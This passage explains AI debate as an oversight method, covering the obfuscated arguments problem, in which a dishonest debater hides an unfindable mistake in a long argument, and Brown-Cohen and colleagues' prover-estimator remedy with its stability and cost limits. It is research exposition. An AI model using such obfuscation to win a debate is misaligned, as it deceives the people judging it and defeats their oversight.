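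This depends on the critic being able to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate, citing experiments that mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. The cited experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and use standard question sets, so they are limited evidence about today's models and about work that no person could check.

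### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can exploit the critic's limits by making an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. Any single step the judge looks at is almost certainly correct.

For example, suppose the debaters disagree about whether 8,633 is prime. The dishonest debater says it is. To support this, he splits the possible factors up to the number's square root, about 93, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97 and challenges the range that contains 89. The judge divides 8,633 by 89 and sees that the claim is false.

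Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such a number, so the honest debater has to guess and has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false claim. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones. After three rounds, the chance that the honest debater has picked the false claim every time is 1 in 1,000.

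The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because many honest arguments are long. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater insists that it contains a mistake, and every step the judge inspects turns out to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, so it is not limited to examples from number theory.

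One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. This prevents obfuscation, but the coder in the earlier example would have to document how and why every piece of the program works.

### Making the critic estimate instead of search

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the critic no longer has to find the mistake. They call the two sides the prover and the estimator:

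1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the original claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

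The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if she is right about its direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so he can give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and give all ten together a probability of zero. The prover has to find a probability that is clearly wrong, but she does not know where the mistake is either. If she picks a range at random, its subclaim is probably true, and the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most 1 point. She therefore earns very little.

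An estimator could abuse this by doubting every honest argument. The proof that an honest prover can still win therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, then:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

*ρ* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning this majority requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks those studies at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being reversed, and the conclusion always changes. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to change as each favourable study is to be reversed, so *ρ* is 4.

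An argument is much less stable when every step has to be right. If an argument has 100 essential steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and exactly one step fails on each occasion, the conclusion is always wrong and *ρ* is 100. When an honest prover cannot find a stable argument, the estimator wins even though the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method errs on the side of safety, giving a dishonest prover no advantage from an unstable argument.

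The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument, and the person at the end must judge correctly. Even then, her expected reward is guaranteed only to be at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* measures how many times the argument divides and the largest reward in the last round is 1. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the guarantee is only 1/256, so training would have to work with a weak signal.

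The other main drawback is the amount of computation the estimator may need. Under the proof, this can grow with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so as far as the proof shows, the method is practical only when each claim has a few subclaims.

These are mathematical results about idealised debaters. The main theorem in an earlier version of one paper relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and fixed. The revised paper, dated July 2026, claims only to mitigate the obfuscated arguments problem, though its title says "avoiding".

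The theorems also assume that correct answers to the subclaims, combined by a known procedure, settle the original question. This holds for testing whether a number is prime, since a number with no factor in any of the ranges is prime. Two debaters could help the traveller find an error in a long itinerary for a restful holiday, but she would still have to decide whether an itinerary without errors is what she means by rest.
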